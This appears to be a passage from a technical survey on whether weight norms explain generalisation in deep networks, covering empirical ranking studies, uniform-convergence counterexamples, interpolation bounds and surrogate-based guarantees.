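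The distance from initialisation and the product of spectral norms also grew with the number of training examples, m, when networks were trained with squared error, which they can minimise with finite weights. Both grew at least as fast as m^0.3, while the test error fell as m^(−0.38). The logistic loss, under which the weights grow without limit, therefore cannot be the only cause of the growth. Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence itself, and they proved that it fails to explain generalisation in some examples.

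These results weaken the case for measuring distance from the starting weights, whose main attraction was that it does not grow with width.

### Ranking networks by their norms

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, varied many more aspects of training. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser (the rule that updates the weights). Repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

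They trained each network until its training loss reached about 0.01, so that a measure couldn't score well just by reflecting how closely each network had fitted the training data. They then compared more than 40 measures with the generalisation gap.

The simplest comparison is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It is the share of network pairs in which the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. τ is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one.

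A measure can score well on τ for the wrong reason. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this collection, so a measure that uses only depth, and orders networks of equal depth at random, gets a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore introduced a controlled score, Ψ. They calculated τ within each group of three networks that differ only in depth, then averaged over all 729 groups. They did the same for the other six settings, and Ψ is the mean of the seven averages. The depth-only measure does well on only one of the seven, so its Ψ is 0.11.

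The table gives both scores on CIFAR-10 and the averages for depth and width. Sharpness measures how fast the loss rises when the weights change slightly, and the version shown scales each change to the size of the weight.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | Only depth changes | Only width changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.17 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.56 | −0.48 | −0.91 | −0.22 |
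| Spectral bound, zero reference | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.24 |
| Spectral bound, starting weights as reference | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.30 | 0.12 | −0.91 | −0.10 |
| l2 distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.17 |
| l2 norm of all weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Sharpness | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.27 |

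Ignoring ties, a measure with a Ψ of 0.31 orders about 66% of matched pairs correctly, and one with a Ψ of −0.48 orders about 26% correctly. For comparison, a measure equal to the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 gets a Ψ of 0.49.

The product of spectral norms ranks networks worse than chance for all seven settings. Dividing it by the margin barely helps (Ψ = −0.46). On SVHN, the spectral bound again does badly (Ψ = −0.46), while the path norm reaches 0.29.

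Depth accounts for much of the failure. The product of the layers' norms usually grows with each added layer, but the deeper networks generalised better. A related measure based on the sum of the Frobenius norms ranks networks of equal depth exactly as their product does. But its score for depth is 0.91 instead of −0.91, and this change alone raises Ψ from 0.12 to 0.38. The product over layers, which much work in the theory of depth aims to control, also makes these measures rank networks of different depths in the wrong order.

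Dropout also reverses the correlation between the norms and the gap. More dropout usually reduces the gap, but in these experiments it tended to increase the norms. When only dropout changes, the average τ is −0.83 for the distance from the starting weights and −0.52 for the l2 norm.

The l2 norm of the weights tracks the generalisation gap slightly better than their distance from the starting weights does, although the arguments for measuring from the starting weights suggest the opposite. Weight decay might explain this, but the distance still correlated negatively with the gap among networks trained without weight decay.

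Among these norms, the path norm has the best record. In the main results, it correlates positively with the gap for all seven settings. However, its τ is barely higher than the depth-only measure's, and depth contributes 0.13 of its Ψ of 0.31.

### What a correlation can show

The theorems allow a small gap when the norm is large, so negative correlations do not contradict them. The correlations do count against the third claim, that norms account for how trained networks behave.

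A positive correlation does not prove that claim either, because changing a training setting can lower both the norm and the gap without the norm affecting the gap. The controlled score separates the effects of different settings, but it does not rule out this possibility when only one setting changes.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much comparing two networks' norms helps to tell which network has the larger gap when up to two of the settings are already known. This measure ignores whether the larger norm goes with the larger or the smaller gap, and the spectral bound does better on it than the other norms they tested. On a scale where 1 means complete information, the spectral bound scores about 0.22 when no settings are known but only 0.08 once the depth is known, so most of its information is about depth.

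One could test the norm's effect directly by adding it to the training objective as a penalty and measuring whether the generalisation gap changes, but Jiang and colleagues point out two problems. The penalty may make training harder, so a failure could be due to poor optimisation. Training may also limit the same norm implicitly. In that case the penalty changes little even if the norm matters, and researchers cannot switch off the implicit effect for comparison.

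*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) uses support vector machines as an example of how a norm can predict error without causing it. These machines hold the margin at 1, so data close to the dividing plane lead to a large norm, and the norm of the learned weights gives a bound on the error. But doubling the weights after training changes the norm without changing any labels. The norm reflects how the data and the training rule interact, so it predicts the error only as long as that rule stays in place.

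This example is a good reason for caution about networks too. A norm may be a useful indicator of generalisation under one training method but not another, even if all the theorems are correct.

### Looking for the worst case

Because an average can hide consistent failures, Dziugaite and colleagues repeated the ranking test with 24 measures and looked at each one's worst result. They trained networks without dropout on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying the width, depth, learning rate and number of training examples.

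Each test case compares two configurations that differ in one setting, such as a depth of 2 and a depth of 3. Ten training runs for each configuration give 100 pairs of networks. The measure's error is the share of these pairs that it ranks the wrong way round, with more weight on pairs that have a larger difference in the gap. Dziugaite and colleagues left out cases in which the difference was mostly noise. They made about 1.6 million ranking evaluations.

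Each of the 24 measures ranked every pair the wrong way round in at least one case, so none beat a coin flip by the worst-case standard. This standard is demanding, since one bad case among thousands is enough to fail it. It is a suitable test of a proposed general explanation of generalisation, but a measure that fails it could still be reliable over a narrower range of networks. On SVHN alone, some measures were quite reliable in 90% of the cases.

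The results for each setting are more informative than the overall verdict:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures predicted the direction of change. They had some help, because the formulas typically divide by √m. Even so, measures based on the product of Frobenius norms sometimes grew with m, mostly in narrow networks with a depth of 2.
- **Depth.** Every measure failed completely in at least one case, and many failed in most of them. On CIFAR-10, no measure's average was much better than a coin flip, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that did well.
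- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 cases remained after removing noise, because changing the width hardly changed the gap. The worst error for every measure was still close to 100%.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

The finding that width barely affects test error agrees with the theory that width need not matter, but it leaves little variation in test error for a norm to explain.

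The two studies disagree about depth partly because their networks differed. Most of the networks in the 2019 study used dropout, and the smaller networks in the 2020 study overfitted CIFAR-10 badly. Both studies found that the path norm does fairly well on average and that spectral norms do poorly.

### Changing the optimiser

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested whether the path norm stays stable when the training method changes but the test error does not. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on 100 to 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. They compared SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

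With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down. With Adam at 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error was similar in all three cases. Each path norm is divided by √m, which accounts for only about a 22-fold fall over this range.

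The trend can also reverse when the learning rate changes. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 images with a growing share of wrong labels, which should make any measure of complexity rise. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.1, the path norm rose with the share of wrong labels, but with a learning rate of 0.001 it fell. Changing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 also reversed the trend.

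The path norm can keep changing after a network has fitted its training data perfectly. It then declined slowly with SGD but kept rising with Adam, although the test error stayed on a similar scale.

They also scored many measures for instability by calculating how much each measure differed between pairs of networks with nearly equal test error. Path norms, spectral distances and standard PAC-Bayes measures were very unstable. The number of weights was perfectly stable, but only because it doesn't depend on training, so stability alone is not evidence that a measure explains anything.

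One possible cause is that the measured norm may differ from the one that training implicitly keeps small. In Zhang and Louis's analysis of linear regression, the same norm can either level off or keep changing steadily as the training set grows, depending on which norm training minimises. Changing the optimiser of a deep network may have a similar effect, though they offer this only as an analogy.

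One objection is that optimisers influence which function a network learns, so a good measure should respond to them. Zhang and Louis agree, and object only to large changes in a measure when performance stays the same. But two networks with the same test error can make different mistakes, so equal test error does not quite settle the point. Their argument is stronger when the two networks compute exactly the same function.

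### Scale invariance

Many modern networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each unit's values over a batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant c multiplies both its values and their standard deviation by c, so c cancels. A network is scale-invariant if multiplying all its weights by c never changes its outputs.

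In a plain ReLU network without bias terms, the margins grow along with the weights. In a scale-invariant network, the weights can grow while the margins stay the same, so dividing a norm by the margin doesn't correct for the growth. The path norm has the same problem, because it rises when all the layers grow together.

Zhang and Louis prove that ordinary-looking training can produce such growth. When the weights of a scale-invariant network are c times larger, a step of a given length changes the function less, so the gradient is c times smaller. An equivalent change then takes a step c times longer, which requires a learning rate c² times as large.

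One can therefore replace a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitable schedule of weight decay, and get exactly the same function at every step of training. After t steps, the weights under the new schedule are α^(−t) times the original ones, for some constant α slightly below 1. With α = 0.9999, they are about 22,000 times larger after 100,000 steps. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights is then far larger under the new schedule, although the test error is the same.

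This is a decisive objection to treating the norm of the raw weights as a cause of good or bad generalisation in such networks, but it has less force against norms that account for the normalisation. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed means and standard deviations, so it can be merged into the preceding layer by dividing that layer's weights by the standard deviation, which removes c. Jiang and colleagues did this for all their networks before computing any measure, so scale invariance of this kind does not explain their negative results. Layer normalisation is harder to remove in this way because it computes a new standard deviation for every input.

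### Pairing a norm with sharpness

PAC-Bayes bounds suggest why a norm might do poorly alone. They depend on the size of the weights relative to how much noise can be added to them before the loss rises much, so a large norm may be harmless if the loss rises slowly around the solution. But when Jiang and colleagues combined the l2 norm with sharpness, the controlled score was 0.398, slightly below the 0.406 for the corresponding sharpness measure without the norm.

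In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) argued that the fixed formula might have lost information. They kept sharpness and complexity separate and tested all 16 pairings of four sharpness measures with four complexity measures. For each architecture and optimiser, they trained about 50 networks with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01.

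Cheng and colleagues defined the gap as the difference between test loss and training loss, not between error rates, and used two tests. The first fits the gap as a linear function of sharpness and complexity and gives R², the share of the variation in the gap that the fit accounts for. The second takes pairs of networks in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and gives the share of pairs in which that network has the larger gap, which they call the contradiction rate.

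The table shows results for networks trained with SGD. It uses the version of sharpness that finds the direction in which a fairly large change to the weights raises the loss most. The R² columns use the l2 norm. VGG13 is a plain convolutional network, ResNet18 and WideResNet are residual networks, and BN stands for batch normalisation.

| Networks | R², norm alone | R², sharpness alone | R², both | Contradictions with l2 norm | With path norm | With spectral norms |
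|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 2.3% | 4.3% | 10.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 3.6% | 9.9% | 30.5% |
| VGG13 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 8.5% | 19.6% | 31.4% |
| ResNet18 without BN | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 6.0% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| VGG13 without BN | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 5.6% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| WideResNet without BN | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 41.4% | 43.3% | 39.6% |

For the three kinds of network with batch normalisation, the l2 norm and sharpness together account for more than 90% of the variation, much more than the 2019 results would suggest. Cheng and colleagues think SGD with weight decay may keep the sizes of the weights balanced during training, so that the l2 norm varies less for reasons unrelated to the function the network computes. This would make the norm informative even though, in principle, rescaling the weights can change it without changing the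 function.

However, the WideResNet result rests on only 24 networks. Adding a second quantity can never lower the R² of a linear fit to the same networks. The contradiction rate leaves out every pair of networks on which sharpness and the norm disagree, so it tends to make pairs of measures look better than single ones. In the VGG13 networks without batch normalisation, the norm has the wrong sign in the fit, so a larger norm goes with a smaller gap at a given sharpness.

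Path norms and spectral norms are less consistent. The path norm alone has an R² of 0.90 for ResNet18 but only 0.18 without batch normalisation. The product of spectral norms alone has an R² of 0.03 for ResNet18, and when paired with sharpness it has the wrong sign in all three kinds of network with batch normalisation.

The l2 norm also tracks test error poorly across different architectures. When Cheng and colleagues pooled ResNet18 and VGG13 networks, with and without batch normalisation, the l2 norm and sharpness gave an R² of 0.19 and a contradiction rate of 27.7%. Replacing the l2 norm with a measure of the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs raised the R² to 0.89 and lowered the contradiction rate to 1.7%. This measure depends only on the function the network computes, so it doesn't change when the weights are rescaled in a way that preserves the function.

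Cheng and colleagues distinguish using a norm to explain generalisation from using it in training. Weight decay often improves test performance, but that does not imply that, among many trained networks, those with smaller norms generalise better. Their results also leave some cases unexplained, such as WideResNet without batch normalisation, where even the best of the 16 pairs had a contradiction rate of 27.7%.

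## Can a bound over a whole class of small-norm networks explain generalisation?

Nearly all the norm-based bounds rely on uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that this makes the bounds grow with the number of training examples, and they proved that in some settings uniform convergence gives a nearly vacuous bound even when the class is as small as possible.

### The smallest class that still gives a guarantee

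A norm limit tightens a uniform convergence bound by removing networks with large weights from the class. Nagarajan and Kolter shrink the class as far as possible by keeping only the classifiers that the training algorithm produces.

Choose a collection T of training sets of size m such that a random training set belongs to T with probability at least 1 − δ. Let H contain the classifiers that the algorithm learns from the training sets in T, and nothing else. The bound is the largest value of

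|true error of f − error of f on S|

over all classifiers f in H and all training sets S in T. Choosing T to make this maximum as small as possible gives the tightest uniform convergence bound for the algorithm. With a smaller class, the bound would no longer cover the algorithm's output with probability 1 − δ.

The maximum includes pairs in which f was not trained on S. It is therefore small only if a classifier trained on one set in T also has a small gap on every other set in T, and this condition fails.

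### A linear classifier and its mirrored training set

In their main example, a few coordinates of each input carry the signal 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The other D coordinates are noise, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D, independently of the label. D is much larger than m. The signal has length 2/√m and the noise has length about √32, or 5.7.

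A linear classifier w·x starts from w = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 1 per example to increase y(w·x), which adds yx to w. The signals all point the same way and add up to 2mu. The noise vectors point in unrelated directions and add up to a vector of length about √(32m).

With m = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the classifier behaves as follows:

- **On a new example**, the signal adds 4 to y(w·x), and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier is wrong only when the noise outweighs the signal, about once in 25,000 examples.
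- **On a training example**, the example's own noise is one of the terms in w, and it adds its squared length, 32. The margin is about 36, so the training error is zero.
- **On a mirrored training example**, with the same signal and label but the opposite noise, that term becomes −32. Now y(w·x) is about −28, and the classifier gets every such example wrong.

The normal distribution is symmetric around zero, so the mirrored training set is as likely as the original. T leaves out at most a proportion δ of all training sets, so for at most 2δ of them, either the set or its mirror image is outside T. If δ is at most 1/4, at least half of all training sets are in T along with their mirror images. H therefore contains a classifier with a true error of about 0.00004 that misclassifies every example in some training set in T, so the gap between its true error and its training error is almost 1.

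By the general theorem, for any ε > 0 and any δ up to 1/4, a large enough D makes the algorithm's generalisation gap at most ε and the tightest uniform convergence bound at least 1 − ε. The ordinary linear bound also fails in this example, because the weight vector has length about 6√m, which makes 2MB/(γ√m) about 1.9 for every m.

Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the construction with a two-layer ReLU network of 100,000 hidden units. The two classes lay on spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as m^(−0.5) when they increased the number of training examples, m, from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives a data set as likely as the original, and the network misclassified every new point. They conjecture that SGD generally finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but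 have tiny distortions around the training points. New examples almost never fall in these distortions, but a uniform convergence bound has to account for them.

### What the theorem leaves open

These examples use gradient descent without explicit regularisation. Nagarajan and Kolter state that uniform convergence may still work with weight decay, so the theorem does not settle whether uniform convergence can justify Bartlett's advice to penalise large weights.

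The theorem also concerns only two-sided bounds, which limit the absolute value of the gap between training error and true error. The dangerous case is a classifier with low training error and high true error, but the mirrored data set shows the opposite, a good classifier that does badly on one sample. Bartlett and Long (2020) object in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that a guarantee of good performance only needs to show that bad models rarely do well on the training data.

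Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, add that the same test gives no information about one-sided bounds. If an algorithm generalises well, its typical outputs all have a low true error, so a one-sided bound over those outputs holds automatically. However, existing proofs bound the absolute value of the difference between true and training error, and Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make them one-sided. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated as one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples. The theorem is therefore a serious objection to existing proof methods, but it does not rule out every bound over a class of small-norm networks.

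### Analysing a simpler classifier instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second predictor that behaves much like the learned one but depends less on the details of the training data. The generalisation gap of the learned predictor f is then the sum of three differences:

The generalisation gap of f equals (true error of f − true error of the surrogate) + (generalisation gap of the surrogate) + (training error of the surrogate − training error of f).

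Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term.

They illustrate this with inputs of n bits, labelled by whether more than half of the bits are 1. Their learner is right everywhere except on the opposites of the training inputs, meaning those inputs with every bit flipped. Such inputs are extremely rare, so with m training inputs the true error is at most m/2^n. But the set of opposites is as likely to be drawn as a training set as the original, and the learner misclassifies every input in it, so uniform convergence fails as before.

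The surrogate comes from redrawing the first k bits of each training input at random. With n = 40, m = 1,000 and k = 20, the true error stays the same on average, and the surrogate gets an opposite input wrong only about once in a million times. The bound on the original learner's gap is then about 0.7%.

One has to choose how much the surrogate discards. A surrogate that ignores the training data has a tiny generalisation gap, but the argument is then circular, because the surrogate's training error equals, on average, the true error one wants to bound.

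Their other example is linear regression with noisy labels, where the learner finds the smallest-norm predictor that fits the training data exactly. The surrogate is the predictor that the same method would find if the labels had no noise. Uniform convergence accounts for the surrogate's error, but a separate argument has to show that fitting the noise does little harm. The result supports uniform convergence as part of an explanation. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* that it does not show that the small norm is what matters. The result also does not cover other predictors with small norms.

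### Sharp bounds for linear models that fit exactly

Another approach keeps the norm limit but considers only predictors with zero training error. This is still a standard form of uniform convergence. It excludes the troublesome pairs of classifier and training set, because a classifier that does badly on a mirrored training set is not in the class for that set.

Zhou and colleagues studied this question in linear regression, using inputs with a few useful coordinates and a very large number of "junk" coordinates, each with a tiny variance. The labels contain noise of variance σ², so no predictor can have an expected squared error below σ². The smallest-norm predictor that fits the training data exactly uses the junk coordinates to fit the noise. As the number of junk coordinates grows, its predictions approach those of linear regression with weight decay on the useful coordinates alone.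 If the total junk variance grows more slowly than the number of training examples m, this predictor's expected error approaches σ².

They compared three classes in this setting:

- With only a norm limit, the largest two-sided gap grows without bound as m increases.
- With only the algorithm's typical outputs, the largest two-sided gap is at least 3σ². Reversing the signs of the junk coordinates gives predictions with a squared error of at least 4σ² on the reversed training set, while their true error is σ².
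- With exact fits whose norm is at most α times the smallest possible, the largest true error approaches α²σ². A predictor with a norm 10% above the minimum therefore has an error of at most 1.21σ².

Neither a small norm nor an exact fit is enough for good generalisation in this setting, but the combination is.

Koehler and colleagues proved the corresponding bound for linear regression on Gaussian inputs in general. Let B² be the average squared length of an input. With high probability, every predictor that fits the training data exactly and has l2 norm at most M satisfies

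true error ≤ (1 + a correction that tends to 0) · M²B²/m.

This is the square of MB/√m, the bound on the Rademacher complexity of linear predictors. An earlier bound had the same form but included a factor of 200,000 (ln m)³. With such a factor, the bound cannot show that the predictor is nearly optimal, because it would have to approach σ² exactly.

The proof uses Gordon's Gaussian minimax theorem, which allows one to replace the whole table of training inputs by two random vectors. After that step, the condition that w fits the data exactly becomes, approximately,

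true error of w ≤ (z·(w − w*))²/m,

where w* is the true weight vector and z is a random vector with the same distribution as an input. The right-hand side measures how well w can match a random direction, much as Rademacher complexity does with random signs. If w has norm at most M, the match is at most about M times the length of z, which gives M²B²/m.

Koehler and colleagues also show that the smallest norm of an exact fit is at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√m/B if the inputs vary in many more than m directions. If σ = 1, ‖w*‖ = 1 and B = 10, this norm is 11 and the bound is 1.21 with 10,000 examples. With a million examples, the norm is 101 and the bound is 1.02, close to the best possible error of 1. A norm that grows with m can therefore give an accurate bound. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example the norm also grows as √m, but there the bound should approach zero because the labels have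 no noise.

These figures leave out the correction, whose constant may be as large as 66. With that constant, the correction can add about 80% to the bound at 10,000 examples, even at 75% confidence.

The theorem also covers other norms. For the l1 norm, it gave the first proof that the smallest-norm exact fit can reach the best possible error on noisy Gaussian data. The proof requires the number of inputs n to grow faster than exponentially in m, a condition that no real dataset meets.

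Later work relaxed the requirement of an exact fit. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, extended the bound to linear predictors with any training error and recovered some classical guarantees for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) then removed the assumption that the labels follow a linear rule plus noise. For squared error and the l2 norm, its bound is roughly

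√(true error) ≤ √(training error) + MB/√m.

If the training error is 0.25 and MB/√m is 0.5, the true error is at most about 1. When the training error is zero, the formula reduces to the 2021 bound.

This result is the strongest answer to the objection that uniform convergence cannot explain why models that fit noise still predict well. It also supports using norms to explain generalisation, because the bound depends on the predictor's norm and not on its number of weights. But the proofs rely on Gaussian data and linear predictors, and Koehler and colleagues describe extending the result to deep networks as an open challenge.

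### Bounds computed from the learned model alone

Bartlett and Long study bounds on the excess error, meaning the true error minus the best possible error, that make no assumptions about the data and depend only on the learned model, the number of examples m and the confidence level. They prove that any such bound must sometimes be loose for the smallest-norm exact fit in linear regression. For some distributions with Gaussian inputs, the excess error is at most of order 1/√m with high probability, but for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time.

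The proof compares two sources of data. In one, the inputs come from a continuous distribution, so a training input never recurs. In the other, they come from a finite list only a constant factor longer than the training set, so new examples often repeat training inputs. At a training input that occurred once, an exact fit returns the noisy training label. When that input recurs with fresh noise, the expected squared error is twice the noise variance, so the excess error is large.

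The smallest-norm fit depends only on the distinct training inputs and the average label at each one. Bartlett and Long arrange the labels of the continuous source so that these have the same distribution as under the repeating source. The source therefore cannot be inferred from the learned model, and a bound that is large enough for the repeating source is too large for the continuous one. Because repeats make the two training sets differ in size, the theorem must also assume that the bound rises by at most a constant factor when the number of examples doubles.

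Koehler and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict their result. The theorem covers bounds on the excess error that use neither the training error nor the noise level. Their bound limits the true error and uses the fact that the training error is zero. It also assumes Gaussian inputs, which excludes the repeating source.

### Why no bound is tight in every case

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a broader limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. They show that no bound computed from the training set and the learned function can be uniformly tight for a class of VC dimension d with at most d/2 training examples.

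Suppose there are d images, any labelling of them is possible, and the learner sees the labels of half of them. One learner always outputs a particular labelling if it fits the training data, and this labelling happens to be correct, so its true error is 0. Another picks at random among all the labellings that fit. It gets about half of the unseen images wrong, so its true error is about 1/4. Both learners can return the same function after seeing the same training set, so a bound that depends only on the function and the training set gives the same value in both cases. That value must differ from at least one of the true errors by 1/8 or more.

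By the general theorem, any such estimate is off by about 1/8 or more, either in at least half of the cases for lucky learners or in about half of all combinations of learner and labelling. The failures are therefore not confined to one unusual distribution.

A bound can also take the algorithm into account, but if the algorithm learns some tasks well, the bound cannot be tight for all the others. In one example with 11 classes, the learned function is either right on every input or wrong on 10 out of 11. Even with a complete description of the algorithm, no method can estimate the function's error to within 0.45 with probability above 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip between the two cases.

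These theorems treat every labelling as possible, but real images do not have arbitrary labels, so the theorems do not show that a norm-based bound is loose for any particular trained network. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may consider uniform tightness unimportant or doubt that the theorems apply to published bounds. They advise stating which distributions or algorithms a bound is meant for. The linear results above already do this by assuming Gaussian inputs.

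### Guarantees by other routes

For realistic networks, norm-based bounds are usually too large to be useful. Lei and Xie's bound for networks with one hidden layer is a rare exception. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed norm-based bounds on the error rate of about 300 million per cent for a small convolutional network on MNIST and 4 × 10^21 per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the usual training loss, which keeps making the weights larger. Some other norm-based bounds cannot be evaluated because they contain unknown constants or require inputs of limited size. The limit on input size is a minor problem for images, since pixel values have a maximum.

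Bazinet and colleagues avoid measuring the original network's complexity. They train a simpler surrogate that has a good guarantee of its own and then count how often the two models disagree on unlabelled examples. The original network can only be wrong where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, so

true error of the network ≤ true error of the surrogate + probability that they disagree.

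Several methods can provide a guarantee for the surrogate. Model compression describes the surrogate in very few bits, which makes the bound for finite classes small. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to randomised surrogates. Sample compression uses models that can be rebuilt from a small part of the training set, so the remaining examples serve almost as a test set. For example, if 100 of 10,000 examples are enough to rebuild a model, its generalisation gap is at most about 17 percentage points at 95% confidence. Pick-To-Learn is a sample-compression method that selects such examples itself during training.

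The table gives the resulting bounds on the error rate of the original networks, in per cent.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based bound | 3 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^21 |
| Surrogate from Pick-To-Learn | 3.9 | 57.1 |
| Surrogate from model compression | 3.5 | 35.1 |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.8 | 28.1 |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8 | 17.4 |
| Measured test error of the network | 0.5 | 5.8 |

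The bounds are far better than the norm-based ones, but much of the improvement comes from held-out data. The best result comes from training a surrogate on a random subset and testing it on the rest, which is an ordinary test-set estimate. For the CIFAR-10 compression result, the surrogate was first trained on half of the training set, and only the later changes were encoded. Those changes took about 30 bytes and improved the model only marginally, if at all.

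The method also works for two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, which classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The loss cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT has a bound of 0.059 and a test loss of 0.012. GPT-2 has a test loss of 0.010, but its bound of 0.152 is not far from the maximum.

Bazinet and colleagues describe two related methods from 2025. Dziugaite and Roy prune a large network to find a much smaller network within it that has low error, then use the smaller network to derive a PAC-Bayes bound. Their method requires gated activations and residual connections. Benjamin Leblanc and Pascal Germain use randomised surrogates and need no extra data, but their method does not cover randomised neural networks for classification into more than two classes.

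After the 2019 result, Nagarajan also used unlabelled data to estimate a network's generalisation without any measure of complexity. The final part of the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* introduces the method.

All these methods are better at certifying that a network generalises than at explaining why. The disagreement bound does not include the original network's norms, width or depth, so a good certificate does not explain why training found a network that generalises. Gastpar and colleagues make the same point about validation sets, which measure performance after training but offer little insight into its causes.
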